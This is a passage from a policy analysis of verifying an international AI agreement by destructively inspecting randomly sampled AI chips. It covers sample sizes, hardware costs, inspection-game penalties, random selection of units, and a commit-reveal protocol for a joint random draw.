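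### Whole servers make a weaker sample

The sample sizes also assume that inspectors draw chips one at a time. If they pull out 38 whole servers instead, they get 304 chips, slightly more than the 298 the formula gives. But if the 1,000 tampered chips fill 125 servers, the inspectors have only about a 32% chance of catching one, because they have in effect made 38 draws, each with a 1% chance of success. To reach 95%, they would need to pull out 295 servers and destroy 2,360 chips.

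If the host had instead altered a single chip in each of 1,000 servers, inspecting the same 38 servers would catch the tampering about 96% of the time. The inspector doesn't know in advance which the host has done, so has to plan for the clustered case.

Sampling larger units gives a lower chance of catching tampering for the same number of chips destroyed. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 accelerators each (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*). If the host's fleet were in such racks, 1,000 tampered chips would fill about 14 of roughly 1,400 racks. Inspectors who removed five racks and took apart all 360 chips would have about a 5% chance of finding a tampered one.

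Drawing chips individually avoids the problem. If a chip can't be removed without its server, inspectors can still take apart only the chip they drew and return the other seven to the host. If the plan has to sample clusters, its designers need to calculate the sample size differently. Plant inspectors have the same difficulty with pests that gather in a few boxes. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, gives a separate calculation for such pests, using a probability distribution that allows for clumping.

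### Tampering within a lot

Drawing one chip from each of the host's 100 production lots is enough to expose any lot that the factory altered completely, but it can miss a lot altered only in part. If 100 of the 1,000 chips in one lot are tampered with, a single chip drawn from that lot has a 10% chance of being one of them. Inspectors would have to draw 29 chips from the lot to have a 95% chance of catching the tampering. Because they don't know which lot to suspect, they have to draw 29 from each of the 100, or 2,900 in total. This is almost the same as the 2,950 in the earlier table for 100 tampered chips anywhere in the fleet, because in both cases inspectors are looking for 100 chips among 100,000.

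The parties should therefore decide whether they want a verdict on every lot or on the fleet as a whole. If only the fleet's total matters, the IAEA has a rule that requires far fewer samples, which is to choose each stratum's sample size as if the entire violation were in that stratum. A diverter who spreads the violation across several strata is less likely to be caught in any one of them but has to escape detection in all of them, so the overall chance of a miss is still about β.

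The manual tests the rule on a plant with seven strata, with a target of a 5% chance of missing a loss of 1,500 kg. It spreads the loss across the strata in three different ways. The inspectors' overall chance of missing it is 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3%, even though their chance of missing it in some individual strata is above 80%. A game-theory calculation in the same manual, which assumes that the diverter spreads the loss in the best possible way, leads to nearly identical samples.

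The hypothetical host has 2,000 chips that have been through a repair depot and 98,000 that have not, and each group is a stratum. If the inspection is meant to catch tampering with 1,000 chips, the rule gives 6 chips from the first stratum and 294 from the second. The total of 300 is barely more than a simple random draw from the whole fleet needs. Six depot chips are enough only for testing the fleet as a whole, so an inspector who particularly suspects the depot should take more from there.

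### Two estimates from 2023

Shavit and Baker each calculated sample sizes for AI chips in 2023. Neither planned to destroy the chips, which affects how well their numbers apply to teardown.

Shavit wanted to know how many chips an inspector must check to catch a forbidden training run. The equation is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

Here s is the number of chips to check in each monitoring period of Tₘ days, and p is the detection probability. H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number that one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the host has. H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and H/(aTC) is that number as a share of the host's chips. This share corresponds to d/N in the teardown formulas.

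The term with e acts as the test's sensitivity. Chips in the logging scheme store a fingerprint on average f times a day, and the inspector would find nothing on a chip that took part in the run but by chance stored no fingerprint. If chips store one fingerprint every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, about 95% of the chips involved would have stored at least one.

Shavit then calculated how many H100s an inspector would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching various runs within 30 days. The first three are language models from the early 2020s, and the last two are projections of larger ones:

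| Training run | Operations | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch and small ones nearly impossible, for the same reason as in the teardown table. A host gains little by using fewer chips for longer. In Shavit's calculations, stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowered the detection probability by less than 5%, because the inspector gets many more chances to catch it. This result depends on inspections continuing at the same rate throughout, so it doesn't apply to a one-time teardown.

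Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system. To catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would check about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That pace may be realistic for reading logs and looking for visible damage, but it is hard to imagine for teardown, which would also destroy more than 2% of the world's chips every year under these assumptions. But teardown may not need such frequent sampling. The monthly schedule is meant to catch runs soon after they end, whereas an altered circuit is still there a year later unless the host removes the chip.

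Baker made a rougher estimate to see whether inspections would cost much more than nuclear ones. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. For comparison, Google had trained PaLM on about 6,000 chips in two months. Baker also assumed that the world had 2.5 billion usable chips, a deliberately extreme figure. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Baker compared this with the IAEA's workload, estimated in the same analysis at about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, plus 25,000 seals.

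The world has far fewer chips than that. The July 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Using that number in Baker's formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the range to about 464 to 4,650 chips a year. For a 95% chance of catching tampering, the range is about 604 to 6,050.

The count, which comes from Epoch AI, is probably too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips and its headline figures exclude chips that chipmakers haven't sold. The sample grows in proportion to the count, so if the true number were twice as high, inspectors would need twice as many chips. Even then, a 90% chance of catching tampering would require destroying fewer than 10,000 chips a year worldwide, which makes destruction conceivable, as Baker's original range did not.

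### The price of the destroyed hardware

Chip prices are mostly private, so they have to be estimated. Epoch AI cites a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the first version and $38,000 to $49,000 for an upgraded one, based mostly on evidence from 2025.

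More recent figures are for complete racks. Mujtaba reports July 2026 estimates from Bank of America's research arm of about $3 million for a Blackwell rack with 72 accelerators and $6 million for one from the newer Rubin generation. Dividing by 72 gives about $41,700 and $83,300 per accelerator. At these prices, the samples for the hypothetical host would cost:

| Chips destroyed | What the sample can find, at 95% | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
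|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10,000 tampered | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 298 | 1,000 tampered | $7.5 million | $12.4 million | $24.8 million |
| 426 | 1,000 tampered, 70% sensitivity | $10.7 million | $17.8 million | $35.5 million |
| 2,950 | 100 tampered | $74 million | $123 million | $246 million |
| 25,886 | 10 tampered | $650 million | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 95,000 | 1 tampered | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $7.9 billion |

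The Blackwell and Rubin figures are somewhat too high for the chips alone, because a rack's price also covers general processors, networking and cooling that inspectors would leave in place. But the design of these racks can also raise the cost. Mujtaba describes Rubin boards that carry two accelerators and a general processor. If the host can't reuse the rest of a board after inspectors take one accelerator from it, the host could lose nearly 600 accelerators in a draw of 298.

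Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Blackwell and Rubin systems will cost some large customers over 15% more from early 2027. That increase would add almost $2 million to the price of 298 Blackwell accelerators.

Losing 298 chips, worth about $12 million, would be a minor expense for a host whose Blackwell fleet cost about $4.2 billion. A fleet of this size might replace about 450 chips a year because of ordinary faults. Losing 2,950 chips would hurt, but a government might accept it for an agreement it badly wanted. No host seems likely to agree to lose 25,886. Hardware cost therefore makes it impractical for a single draw to reliably detect tampering that affects fewer than about 100 chips in 100,000. The laboratory may well set a stricter limit, since it has to take apart every chip the inspectors bring.

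## When the host tampers with only a few chips

If the host has tampered with ten of its 100,000 chips, a random draw of 298 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. If it has tampered with one, the chance is 0.3%. If it has tampered with 1,000, the draw has a 95% chance of including at least one. How much this weakness matters depends on what a host could do with one to ten tampered chips.

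### Where a few chips are enough

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check that nobody is using capable models for forbidden research. It concludes that monitoring chips would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all of the relevant clusters.

The host needs to tamper with only one machine to get a secret that the machine holds or a signature that it can produce. Many current processors can run code in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and attest to what ran there. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes checking a developer's proprietary software this way, so that the software stays private and outsiders get only a signed certificate. It also warns that researchers have extracted the signing keys of current processors with equipment costing under $1,000.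 A developer that hosts its own machines could use such a key to forge certificates.

The designers of these processors don't claim to stop physical attacks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one of the main commercial systems, the security model assumes that the cloud company may misuse its control of the software. It also assumes that the company won't physically attack the chip, which an inspector can't assume about a rival state.

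Even if the draw selects a machine the host tampered with, teardown may not reveal the tampering, because it can catch only a host that has altered the chip itself. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes attacks disclosed in 2025 that work from outside the processor. A host that used one and then removed its equipment would probably leave a chip whose circuits match the design exactly.

### How many chips a host would choose to alter

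A host that knows the size of the draw can choose how many chips to tamper with. Let f = n/N be the share of the fleet that inspectors destroy, which is 0.00298 in the example. The chance that inspectors miss all d tampered chips is about (1 − f)^d, which is very close to e^(−fd) when f is small.

Suppose that each tampered chip is worth g to the host, but only if inspectors find none of them. With no penalty for getting caught, the host's expected gain is:

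g × d × e^(−fd)

Tampering with more chips increases the host's potential gain but lowers its chance of escaping detection. The expected gain is greatest when d = 1/f, or about 336 chips, and the host then has a 37% chance of escape. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which d also equals 1/f. If testers sample one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

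Now add a penalty F, which the host pays if inspectors find a tampered chip. Its expected payoff becomes:

g × d × e^(−fd) − F × (1 − e^(−fd))

Tampering pays only if this is above zero, which rearranges to:

1 + (g/F) × d > e^(fd)

Plotted against d, the left side is a straight line and the right side is a curve that bends upward. Both start at 1. The line starts with slope g/F and the curve with slope f, so if g/F is no greater than f, the line never rises above the curve. Tampering therefore never pays, for any number of chips, once:

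F/g ≥ 1/f = N/n

In the example, the penalty has to be at least 336 times what one tampered chip is worth. If the laboratory recognizes only 70% of tampered chips, f falls by 30% and the minimum penalty rises to 479 times what one tampered chip is worth.

When the penalty is too small to deter, the host's best choice is to tamper with N/n − F/g chips:

| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain per chip | Host's best number of chips | Chance of escape | Expected payoff, in units of g |
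|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 336 | 37% | 123 |
| 100 | 236 | 50% | 66 |
| 200 | 136 | 67% | 24 |
| 300 | 36 | 90% | 2 |
| 336 or more | 0 | – | 0 |

A larger penalty makes the host tamper with fewer chips, which makes the tampering harder to detect. When the penalty is just below the threshold, cheating is barely worthwhile, but a host that cheats anyway will almost never be caught. An inspector who sees years of clean samples can't tell this host from an honest one.

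For some kinds of cheating, almost any response to a broken treaty would cost a state more than the threshold. If a tampered chip is worth about $41,700 to the host, roughly the price of a Blackwell accelerator, a penalty of $14 million is enough.

### When the gain doesn't grow chip by chip

The calculation assumes that every tampered chip adds the same amount. A secret training run may be worthless until it has enough chips, while a stolen key may deliver the whole prize with the first one. Let G be the total gain from a project that needs a given number of chips, and β the chance that inspectors miss all of them. The host does better by staying honest if:

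F/G > β / (1 − β)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control in general. With 298 chips drawn from 100,000, it gives:

| Chips the project needs | Chance of escape | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 335 |
| 10 | 97% | 33 |
| 100 | 74% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.05 |

Suppose a project is worth $1 billion to the host. If it needs 1,000 tampered chips, a penalty of a little over $50 million is enough to deter it, but if it needs only one, the penalty has to be about $335 billion. Inspectors could destroy more chips instead, but even with a penalty of ten times the gain, they would need to destroy 9,091 chips to deter a one-chip project.

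Hosts may also cooperate. Shavit points out that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run. For example, 100 companies that each own 100,000 chips could each contribute ten tampered ones. Inspectors who draw 298 chips from one company then have a 3% chance of catching the scheme. If they draw 298 from every company, the chance rises to 95%, but they destroy 29,800 chips. Shavit proposes treating all hosts as one large host, though he expects this to be feasible only for the largest training runs.

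### Whether the penalty would deter

The model also assumes that a host loses its gain if caught. This is reasonable when inspectors interrupt a training run, but finding the altered chip six months later cannot recover a stolen model. If the host keeps what it gained, the threshold of 336 is too low. A host that tampers with 1,000 chips would gain 1,000g and face an expected penalty of only about 319g. Deterring it would take a penalty of about 1,053 times the gain per chip.

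Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. This fits a state that values the agreement, or at least its reputation, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage within months might not care if its cheating is discovered afterwards.

The penalty must also be believable. Between rival states, it would probably consist of the other side leaving the agreement, imposing sanctions or resuming its own forbidden work, all of which also hurt the side that imposes them. A host might reasonably doubt that its rival would abandon a valuable agreement over one altered chip, and that doubt lowers F in the case where it needs to be highest.

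Nobody knows F/G precisely either. Avenhaus and Krieger say in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that in many applications analysts can estimate such gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. They add that one detection probability can't serve for several states with different incentives. When IAEA administrators tried to set one, the statistician Carl A. Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Two rivals that accept equal sampling rates may therefore not be equally deterred.

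Not knowing the payoffs makes it hard to predict whether an inspection plan will deter cheating, but it is less of a problem for choosing the plan. In many of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, the plan that works best against a host sure to cheat is also in the "cone of deterrence", the set of plans that keep a deterrable host honest. The term comes from the game theorist Marc Kilgour. In those models, an inspector can use that plan without knowing which kind of host it faces.

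### Committing to inspect

These calculations belong to the study of *inspection games*, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may gain by breaking a rule. The field grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as seismic activity under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behavior, a higher aim than catching violators.

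The inspector also responds to incentives. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In the model, the inspector checks passengers just often enough that the expected fine for a fare dodger equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking one passenger in 20. If the fine doubles, the inspector checks one in 40, so dodging still costs €3 on average. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls a closely related result the "paradox of penalties". A larger penalty leads to fewer audits, and the rate of compliance depends only on the auditor's own costs and benefits.

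An inspector of AI chips would also be tempted to skip inspections. After several years without finding a violation, each draw would seem like an expensive formality that risks a false alarm and a diplomatic quarrel. In Avenhaus's arms-control model, full compliance can't last if the inspector is free to skip inspections and false alarms are possible. If the host were certain to comply, the inspector would prefer not to inspect, and then the host would prefer to cheat.

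The solution is for the inspector to announce a strategy and commit to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. If the host believes the inspector will always inspect, its best response can be to comply. The parties can build this commitment into the agreement by fixing the number of chips drawn each year and requiring the draw to go ahead regardless of earlier results. They should also limit the harm a false alarm does to an honest host, because the risk of being punished anyway makes honesty less attractive.

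### Sampling critical machines more heavily

Commitment doesn't change the odds for a one-chip project, so the parties need other protections for the machines where one chip matters. Avenhaus reports that, in arms control models with several strata, cheating concentrates in the strata where it is more profitable, and inspectors should put more effort there.

Suppose that only 200 of the host's chips run confidential evaluations or check the logs of other machines. If these form their own stratum, the samples needed for a 95% chance of detection are:

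| Tampered chips among the 200 | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 1 | 190 |

To detect tampering with ten chips anywhere in the fleet, inspectors would have to destroy 25,886 chips. If the sensitive work is confined to 200 chips, they would have to destroy only 51, worth about $2 million at Blackwell prices. The host would then have to replace a quarter of the chips doing sensitive work after each draw, which is expensive but possible. Detecting a single tampered chip would still be impractical, because inspectors would have to destroy nearly all 200.

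This works only if the sensitive work is confined to the 200. A chip's role usually depends on software and cabling, so a host could run the same evaluation on an ordinary machine with a tampered chip. The agreement has to specify which machines may do the work, and inspectors need a way to reject results from any others.

A host may also respond by cheating elsewhere. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose that part. Heavy sampling of the evaluation machines therefore does little good if the host can steal the same model from another machine that is lightly sampled. Baker and colleagues leave aside the possibility that a violator combines smaller violations across several parts.

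### Checking many chips without destroying them

Nuclear inspectors regularly face a version of the few-chip problem. Avenhaus and Krieger describe storage sites that hold 80 to 190 sealed casks of spent reactor fuel, with 19 fuel elements in each. A single element contains roughly enough plutonium for the IAEA to consider a bomb possible, so even one broken seal matters. With 100 casks, inspectors have to check 95 seals for a 95% chance of finding the broken one. They can do this because checking a seal destroys nothing and takes about five minutes, so all 95 take about eight hours.

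AI inspectors could likewise use a weaker test on many more chips. If ten chips had been tampered with, a test that detects only 26% of tampered chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one when applied to the entire fleet. A test that detects half of tampered chips, applied to a fifth of the fleet, would have about a 65% chance. Tearing down 298 chips with a perfect detection rate would have a 3% chance.

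As with laboratory tests, these figures hold only if misses are independent from chip to chip. A visual check would miss a circuit hidden in the chips at the factory every time, so screening is most useful against tampering after delivery. Inspectors can send anything suspicious to the laboratory in addition to the random sample.

Scher and Thiergart expect that verifying that nobody has modified a chip will be easy if the chip has good tamper-evident features to begin with, but existing fleets may lack them. If the test requires equipment that inspectors can't bring to the data center, they could borrow the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest keeping a reserve stock to swap in while selected chips are away, although their scheme is for checking location. If the inspectors represented a rival, the host would worry that they had added something to a returned chip, so it might prefer never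 to put that chip back into service.

Monitoring can also make it harder to tamper with a chip secretly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are on and off, and that owners explain any gaps, since altering a chip would usually require powering it down. They also suggest tamper-resistant cameras, installed by a trusted party and positioned so that the footage reveals nothing about the computations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that reasonable assurance would likely require some combination of cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspectors. Power logs are only as reliable as the device that keeps them, so cameras are a useful independent check.

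### Drawing again at unpredictable times

If draws take place on the first day of every quarter, a host can tamper with chips on the second day and use them for three months until the next draw. Random dates remove that safe period, but they help less than one might expect.

Avenhaus and Krieger model a year that ends with a full check certain to find any violation. The inspector can make one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If the visit always comes at midyear, a host can keep a violation going for six months. The inspector's best random plan is to choose among the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which lowers the average duration to 5.5 months. If the host can wait to see when the inspector comes before deciding, the average returns to six months.

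Those results assume that a visit never misses tampering. When it can, the authors' formulas give an average of just over 5.6 months if each visit draws 298 chips and the host has tampered with 1,000. If the host has tampered with only one, the average is almost the full 12 months, because the draw hardly ever includes that chip. Teardown also has no equivalent of the full check at the end of the year, so a single tampered chip could remain in service indefinitely.

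In the model, the host gains by waiting because it knows that the inspector has only one visit. The parties can avoid this by not fixing the number of draws in advance. They could hold a daily lottery with a 4 in 365 chance of triggering a draw, which gives four draws a year on average. A draw on Monday then doesn't change the chance of another on Tuesday. A host that needs 60 days with its tampered chips would face a 48% chance of at least one draw in that time, whereas under a quarterly schedule it could avoid all of them. A host that needs only two days would face about a 2% chance. The agreement would also need an annual limit on destroyed chips, and the host shouldn't be able to tell when inspectors have reached it.

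More draws also give inspectors more chances to find a chip that stays tampered with, but they help little if a large fleet contains only one such chip. Drawing 298 chips four times a year for ten years would have only an 11% chance of including it, and would destroy 11,920 chips.

Spreading inspections over more visits can increase the total number of checks needed. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how many checks inspectors must make to find one broken seal among 100 within six months on average. They need 84 checks a year with one annual visit, 100 with two, and 138 with three. For a small group of critical chips, a few large draws may therefore destroy less hardware than many small ones.

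### Requiring several chips to agree

The parties can also design their systems so that a host gains little from one tampered chip. Suppose a log entry or evaluation result counts only if two chips, chosen at random from the fleet, produce it independently. With ten tampered chips among 100,000, the chance that both chosen chips are tampered is about 1 in 110 million. To raise that chance to 1%, the host would have to tamper with about 10,000 chips, and tearing down 29 randomly chosen chips would then have a 95% chance of catching the host.

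The host mustn't control which chips get the job, and it mustn't be able to repeat the job until two tampered chips are picked together. The two chips should also have different origins, since one altered production lot could supply both. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar inside each device, where two security processors follow the same specification and each rival bloc makes one of them. If their outputs differ, the device locks down. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. They say that an increase in overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost wouldn't rule out the idea.

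Sakurai's proposal adds a second signature instead of a second processor. The organization that guards a machine issues a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and anyone who checks an attestation also checks that certificate. A key stolen from a machine outside the organization's control is then useless, because that machine's processor has no certificate. The organization can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took about five milliseconds on two of the systems Sakurai tested.

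Sakurai's design assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the guarded machines, but in an agreement between states the host can reach all of them. The inspector or a joint body would have to issue the certificates, and only for machines it can watch.

Requiring chips to agree protects the correctness of a result, but it doesn't keep the model secret, because one tampered chip can leak data on its own. Splitting the model across chips helps somewhat, since a tampered chip would then leak only its own part unless it could obtain the rest from its neighbors. Large models are already split this way because their weights don't fit in one chip's memory.

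### Letting chance choose the machine that goes into service

Some machines have to be trustworthy on their own, such as a server that evaluates one side's confidential model for the other. For such a machine, the parties can prepare 20 identical units, choose one at random to use, and send the other 19 to a laboratory for destructive inspection. If the host has tampered with one unit, that unit has a 5% chance of going into service. If the host has tampered with two or more, at least one will reach the laboratory.

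With one accelerator per unit, this would cost about $800,000 at Blackwell prices. Getting the same 5% risk for a single tampered chip in the fleet would mean destroying 95,000 chips. The method works against a lone tampered unit even if the laboratory is unskilled, since destroying the unit removes the threat whether or not technicians recognize it. The laboratory's skill matters much more if the host has tampered with all 20 units in the same way, because a tampered unit is then certain to go into service if technicians can't recognize the tampering.

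The idea comes from work at Los Alamos National Laboratory on verifying nuclear weapons. An inspector wants to measure a secret object, such as a warhead component, to confirm that it is what the host claims. The host won't release the raw measurements, so the instrument shows only a red or green light. The inspector has to trust this instrument even though the host controls it and won't hand it over afterwards, because it may hold secrets.

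MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, set out a solution in four steps:

1. The host presents several identical copies of the instrument or one of its components.
2. The inspector randomly chooses one or more copies for the measurement.
3. The inspector randomly chooses one or more others to examine later in its own facility.
4. If the copies are still identical, validating the examined copy also validates the one in use.

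The inspector never needs access to the instrument that measured the secret object. The inspector takes the other copy home and has enough time there to reverse-engineer it completely. Because neither side knows beforehand which copy will go where, the host can't easily alter one without risking that the inspector takes it home.

The paper warns that random selection does not solve every problem. It makes limits on time and access easier to handle, but the inspector still has to validate the hardware and software. The inspector also has to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken basis for believing that neither copy has changed since the selection. This is especially difficult for a large instrument in the host's building, far from the border. The paper therefore recommends using random selection alongside other tools, such as joint design and functional testing.

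They also recommend building instruments from modules, such as a radiation detector with six separate slabs, any of which the inspector could choose and take home. Small modules are cheaper to copy and easier to transport, but very small ones are easier to lose track of. An inspector of AI chips faces a similar trade-off when choosing between a server, a board and a bare chip.

A second paper, by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, deals with a conflict over who touches the instrument last. The host wants a final private inspection to make sure it won't leak secrets, and the inspector wants one to make sure it tells the truth. The authors resolve this with a longer procedure:

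1. Both sides develop the instrument together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand.
2. The host certifies several copies as safe for its secrets.
3. The inspector randomly chooses one certified copy for use and one or more to take away, and the parties store the rest as spares under joint seal.
4. The inspector examines the copies it took away.
5. Both sides test the chosen instrument in the host's facility.
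6. They use it for the inspection.

The host must guard the instrument from certification until use, and the inspector must guard it from selection until use. The inspector must also guard the copies taken home until they arrive. The authors caution that random selection and the custody it requires can become "cumbersome and expensive" if carried to extremes, and that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood". Earlier work had only partly demonstrated joint development, and the authors knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow on site.

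For an evaluation server, the host could check all 20 units for hidden transmitters and the inspector could then choose among them. But the server would run for months, and someone with physical access could steal its key at any time. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host such machines, and calls cloud companies natural candidates because they tightly control their buildings. Two rival states may struggle to find a cloud company that neither could pressure, in which case they would have to guard the server together.

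## Who picks the chips and how the draw is made

The sample sizes above assume that every chip in a stratum is equally likely to be selected. If the host can predict or steer the selection, it can keep its tampered chips out of the sample, however many others the inspectors destroy. The host, in turn, has reason to worry about the inspector's motives if the inspector can steer the selection. The parties therefore have to agree on who picks the chips as well as how many to pick.

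### Four possible choosers

A host that picks the chips itself can hand over only untampered ones. Requiring it to use a random number generator doesn't help if it runs the generator in private. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been tampered with, a random draw of 298 chips has about a 1 in 20 chance of missing them all. The host can use a computer to repeat the draw until this happens, which takes a moment, and present the result as its first attempt. Knowing the list early is nearly as useful to the host as choosing it. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, point out that a manufacturer who can predict which items an auditor will test can falsify all the others.

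If the inspector picks the chips, the host risks espionage. If 200 chips run confidential evaluations, as in the earlier example, the inspector could take them all in one visit, whereas a random draw of 298 from the whole fleet would include fewer than one of them on average. The inspector could also disrupt an important training run by removing chips from it. Worse, an agent inside the data center could alter a single chip for the inspector to pick, and that chip would fail the host under a zero-acceptance plan. The inspector's own government also faces a risk, since the host might bribe the official who picks the chips.

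In Avellar and Grunewald's return scheme, US officials or accredited auditors would generate the list of chips. That may suit an export regulator, but a rival state has less reason to accept it. MacArthur and colleagues could let the inspector choose because the host offered identical copies of an instrument it had already certified as safe, but working AI chips differ in what they are doing and what data they hold.

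A third party, such as an international agency, has less reason to seek either side's secrets. But each side may suspect that the other has bribed, hacked or threatened it. For oversight of chip factories, Aarne and Petrie suggest an international body that member states staff or monitor, separate oversight by each key state, or both. Having staff from both sides in the room makes the draw harder to rig, but it also means more people could leak the list.

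In a joint random draw, both sides contribute to the result and neither controls it, so the host can't steer the draw away from its tampered chips and the inspector can't target chips that would reveal secrets. The draw also protects an honest inspector from false accusations. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same aims for its work on public randomness, including preventing auditors from biasing selections, "or being accused of it", and keeping the people they audit from knowing the selections in advance.

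### A joint draw, step by step

Two parties who distrust each other can produce a random result without a referee. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and have to decide who gets the car. Neither will accept a coin that the other flips out of sight. In the simplest version, Alice picks a number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it that he can't reverse. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals it, and Bob checks that it matches what she sent, so she can't change her number after hearing his guess.

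A draw of chips needs a much longer random number than a coin flip, but it can use the same idea, with a hash as the scrambled form. The host has already committed to its inventory by this point. The draw could then go as follows:

1. Both sides sign a statement with the hash of the inventory, the number of chips to draw from each stratum, the hash of the selection program, the deadlines and the rules for anything that goes wrong.
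2. Each side generates a secret random number of about 77 digits on its own equipment.
3. Each side adds its name and the date to its number, hashes the result and sends the hash to the other side.
4. Once both hashes have arrived, the host reveals its number and then the inspector does the same.
5. Each side checks the other's number against the hash it received.
6. They add the two numbers, keep the last 77 digits and hash these together with the signed statement. The result is the *seed*.
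7. The selection program turns the seed into a list of chips, and both sides confirm that they got the same list.

The signed statement is needed because a side that can settle a detail after seeing the random numbers can influence the result. Kelsey and colleagues call it essential to specify everything in advance. In their example of an election audit, officials would specify the polling places, how many to select, the program, the source of randomness, the exact moment they will use it, and what happens if it fails.

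The program can be very short. It hashes the seed together with the number 1, treats the result as a large number and divides it by 100,000. The remainder, plus one, is the inventory row of the first chip. The program does the same with 2, 3 and so on, skipping rows already drawn, until it has 298 rows. Kelsey and colleagues recommend a similar method and require the program to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same list. Anyone with the seed can then recompute the selection years later. Each side can also write its own version and use invented seeds to check that both give the same list. The method also works if the host hashed each inventory row separately, because the program selects row numbers.

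The hashes have to be long because taking remainders of short numbers makes some chips more likely to be picked than others. If the program picked one of ten chips using a random number from 0 to 255, six of the chips would each have 26 chances in 256 and the other four would each have 25. With a 64-character hash and 100,000 chips, the difference is far too small to matter.

### Why one honest party is enough

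Suppose each side contributes a digit, and the result is the last digit of their sum. The host commits to 7. If the inspector's digit is 0, the result is 7; if it is 1, the result is 8; and if it is 3, the result is 0. Each of the inspector's ten possible digits gives a different result, so if the inspector picks at random, all ten results are equally likely, whatever digit the host committed to. Likewise, if the host picks at random, a dishonest inspector can't bias the result.

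The argument depends on each side choosing its number without knowing the other's. A host that hacks the inspector's computer and reads the inspector's number before committing to its own can try millions of numbers until one gives a harmless list. The inspector should therefore generate its number shortly before the exchange, on a machine that has never been online.

Each side adds its name to its number before hashing, so that neither can pass off the other's hash as its own. Without the names, the side that reveals second could submit a copy of the other's hash, wait for the other to reveal its number, and then reveal the same one. The sum of two identical digits is always even, so half of the results would be impossible.

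Other states that rely on the inspection may worry that the host and the inspector have made a secret deal. These states can contribute their own numbers in the same way. The seed is unpredictable as long as one contributor is honest, even if all the others collude.

### When the last to reveal refuses

One side has to reveal last, and by then it can work out the list of chips to be inspected. If the host is last and sees a tampered chip on the list, it can report a power cut and ask to start again. With 1,000 tampered chips, allowing one restart without penalty raises the host's chance of escaping detection from 5% to about 10%. Three restarts raise it to about 19%, and ten raise it to 43%.

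Blum anticipated that a party who dislikes the result might claim that a message never arrived. His remedy was to have both parties sign their messages, so that a judge could order them to finish. Rival states have no such judge, so their agreement has to ensure that neither side gains by refusing. It should treat a failure to reveal by the deadline as a failed inspection, with the same consequences as a confirmed tampered chip. If the consequences are any lighter, a cheating host will refuse whenever it sees a list that includes tampered chips.

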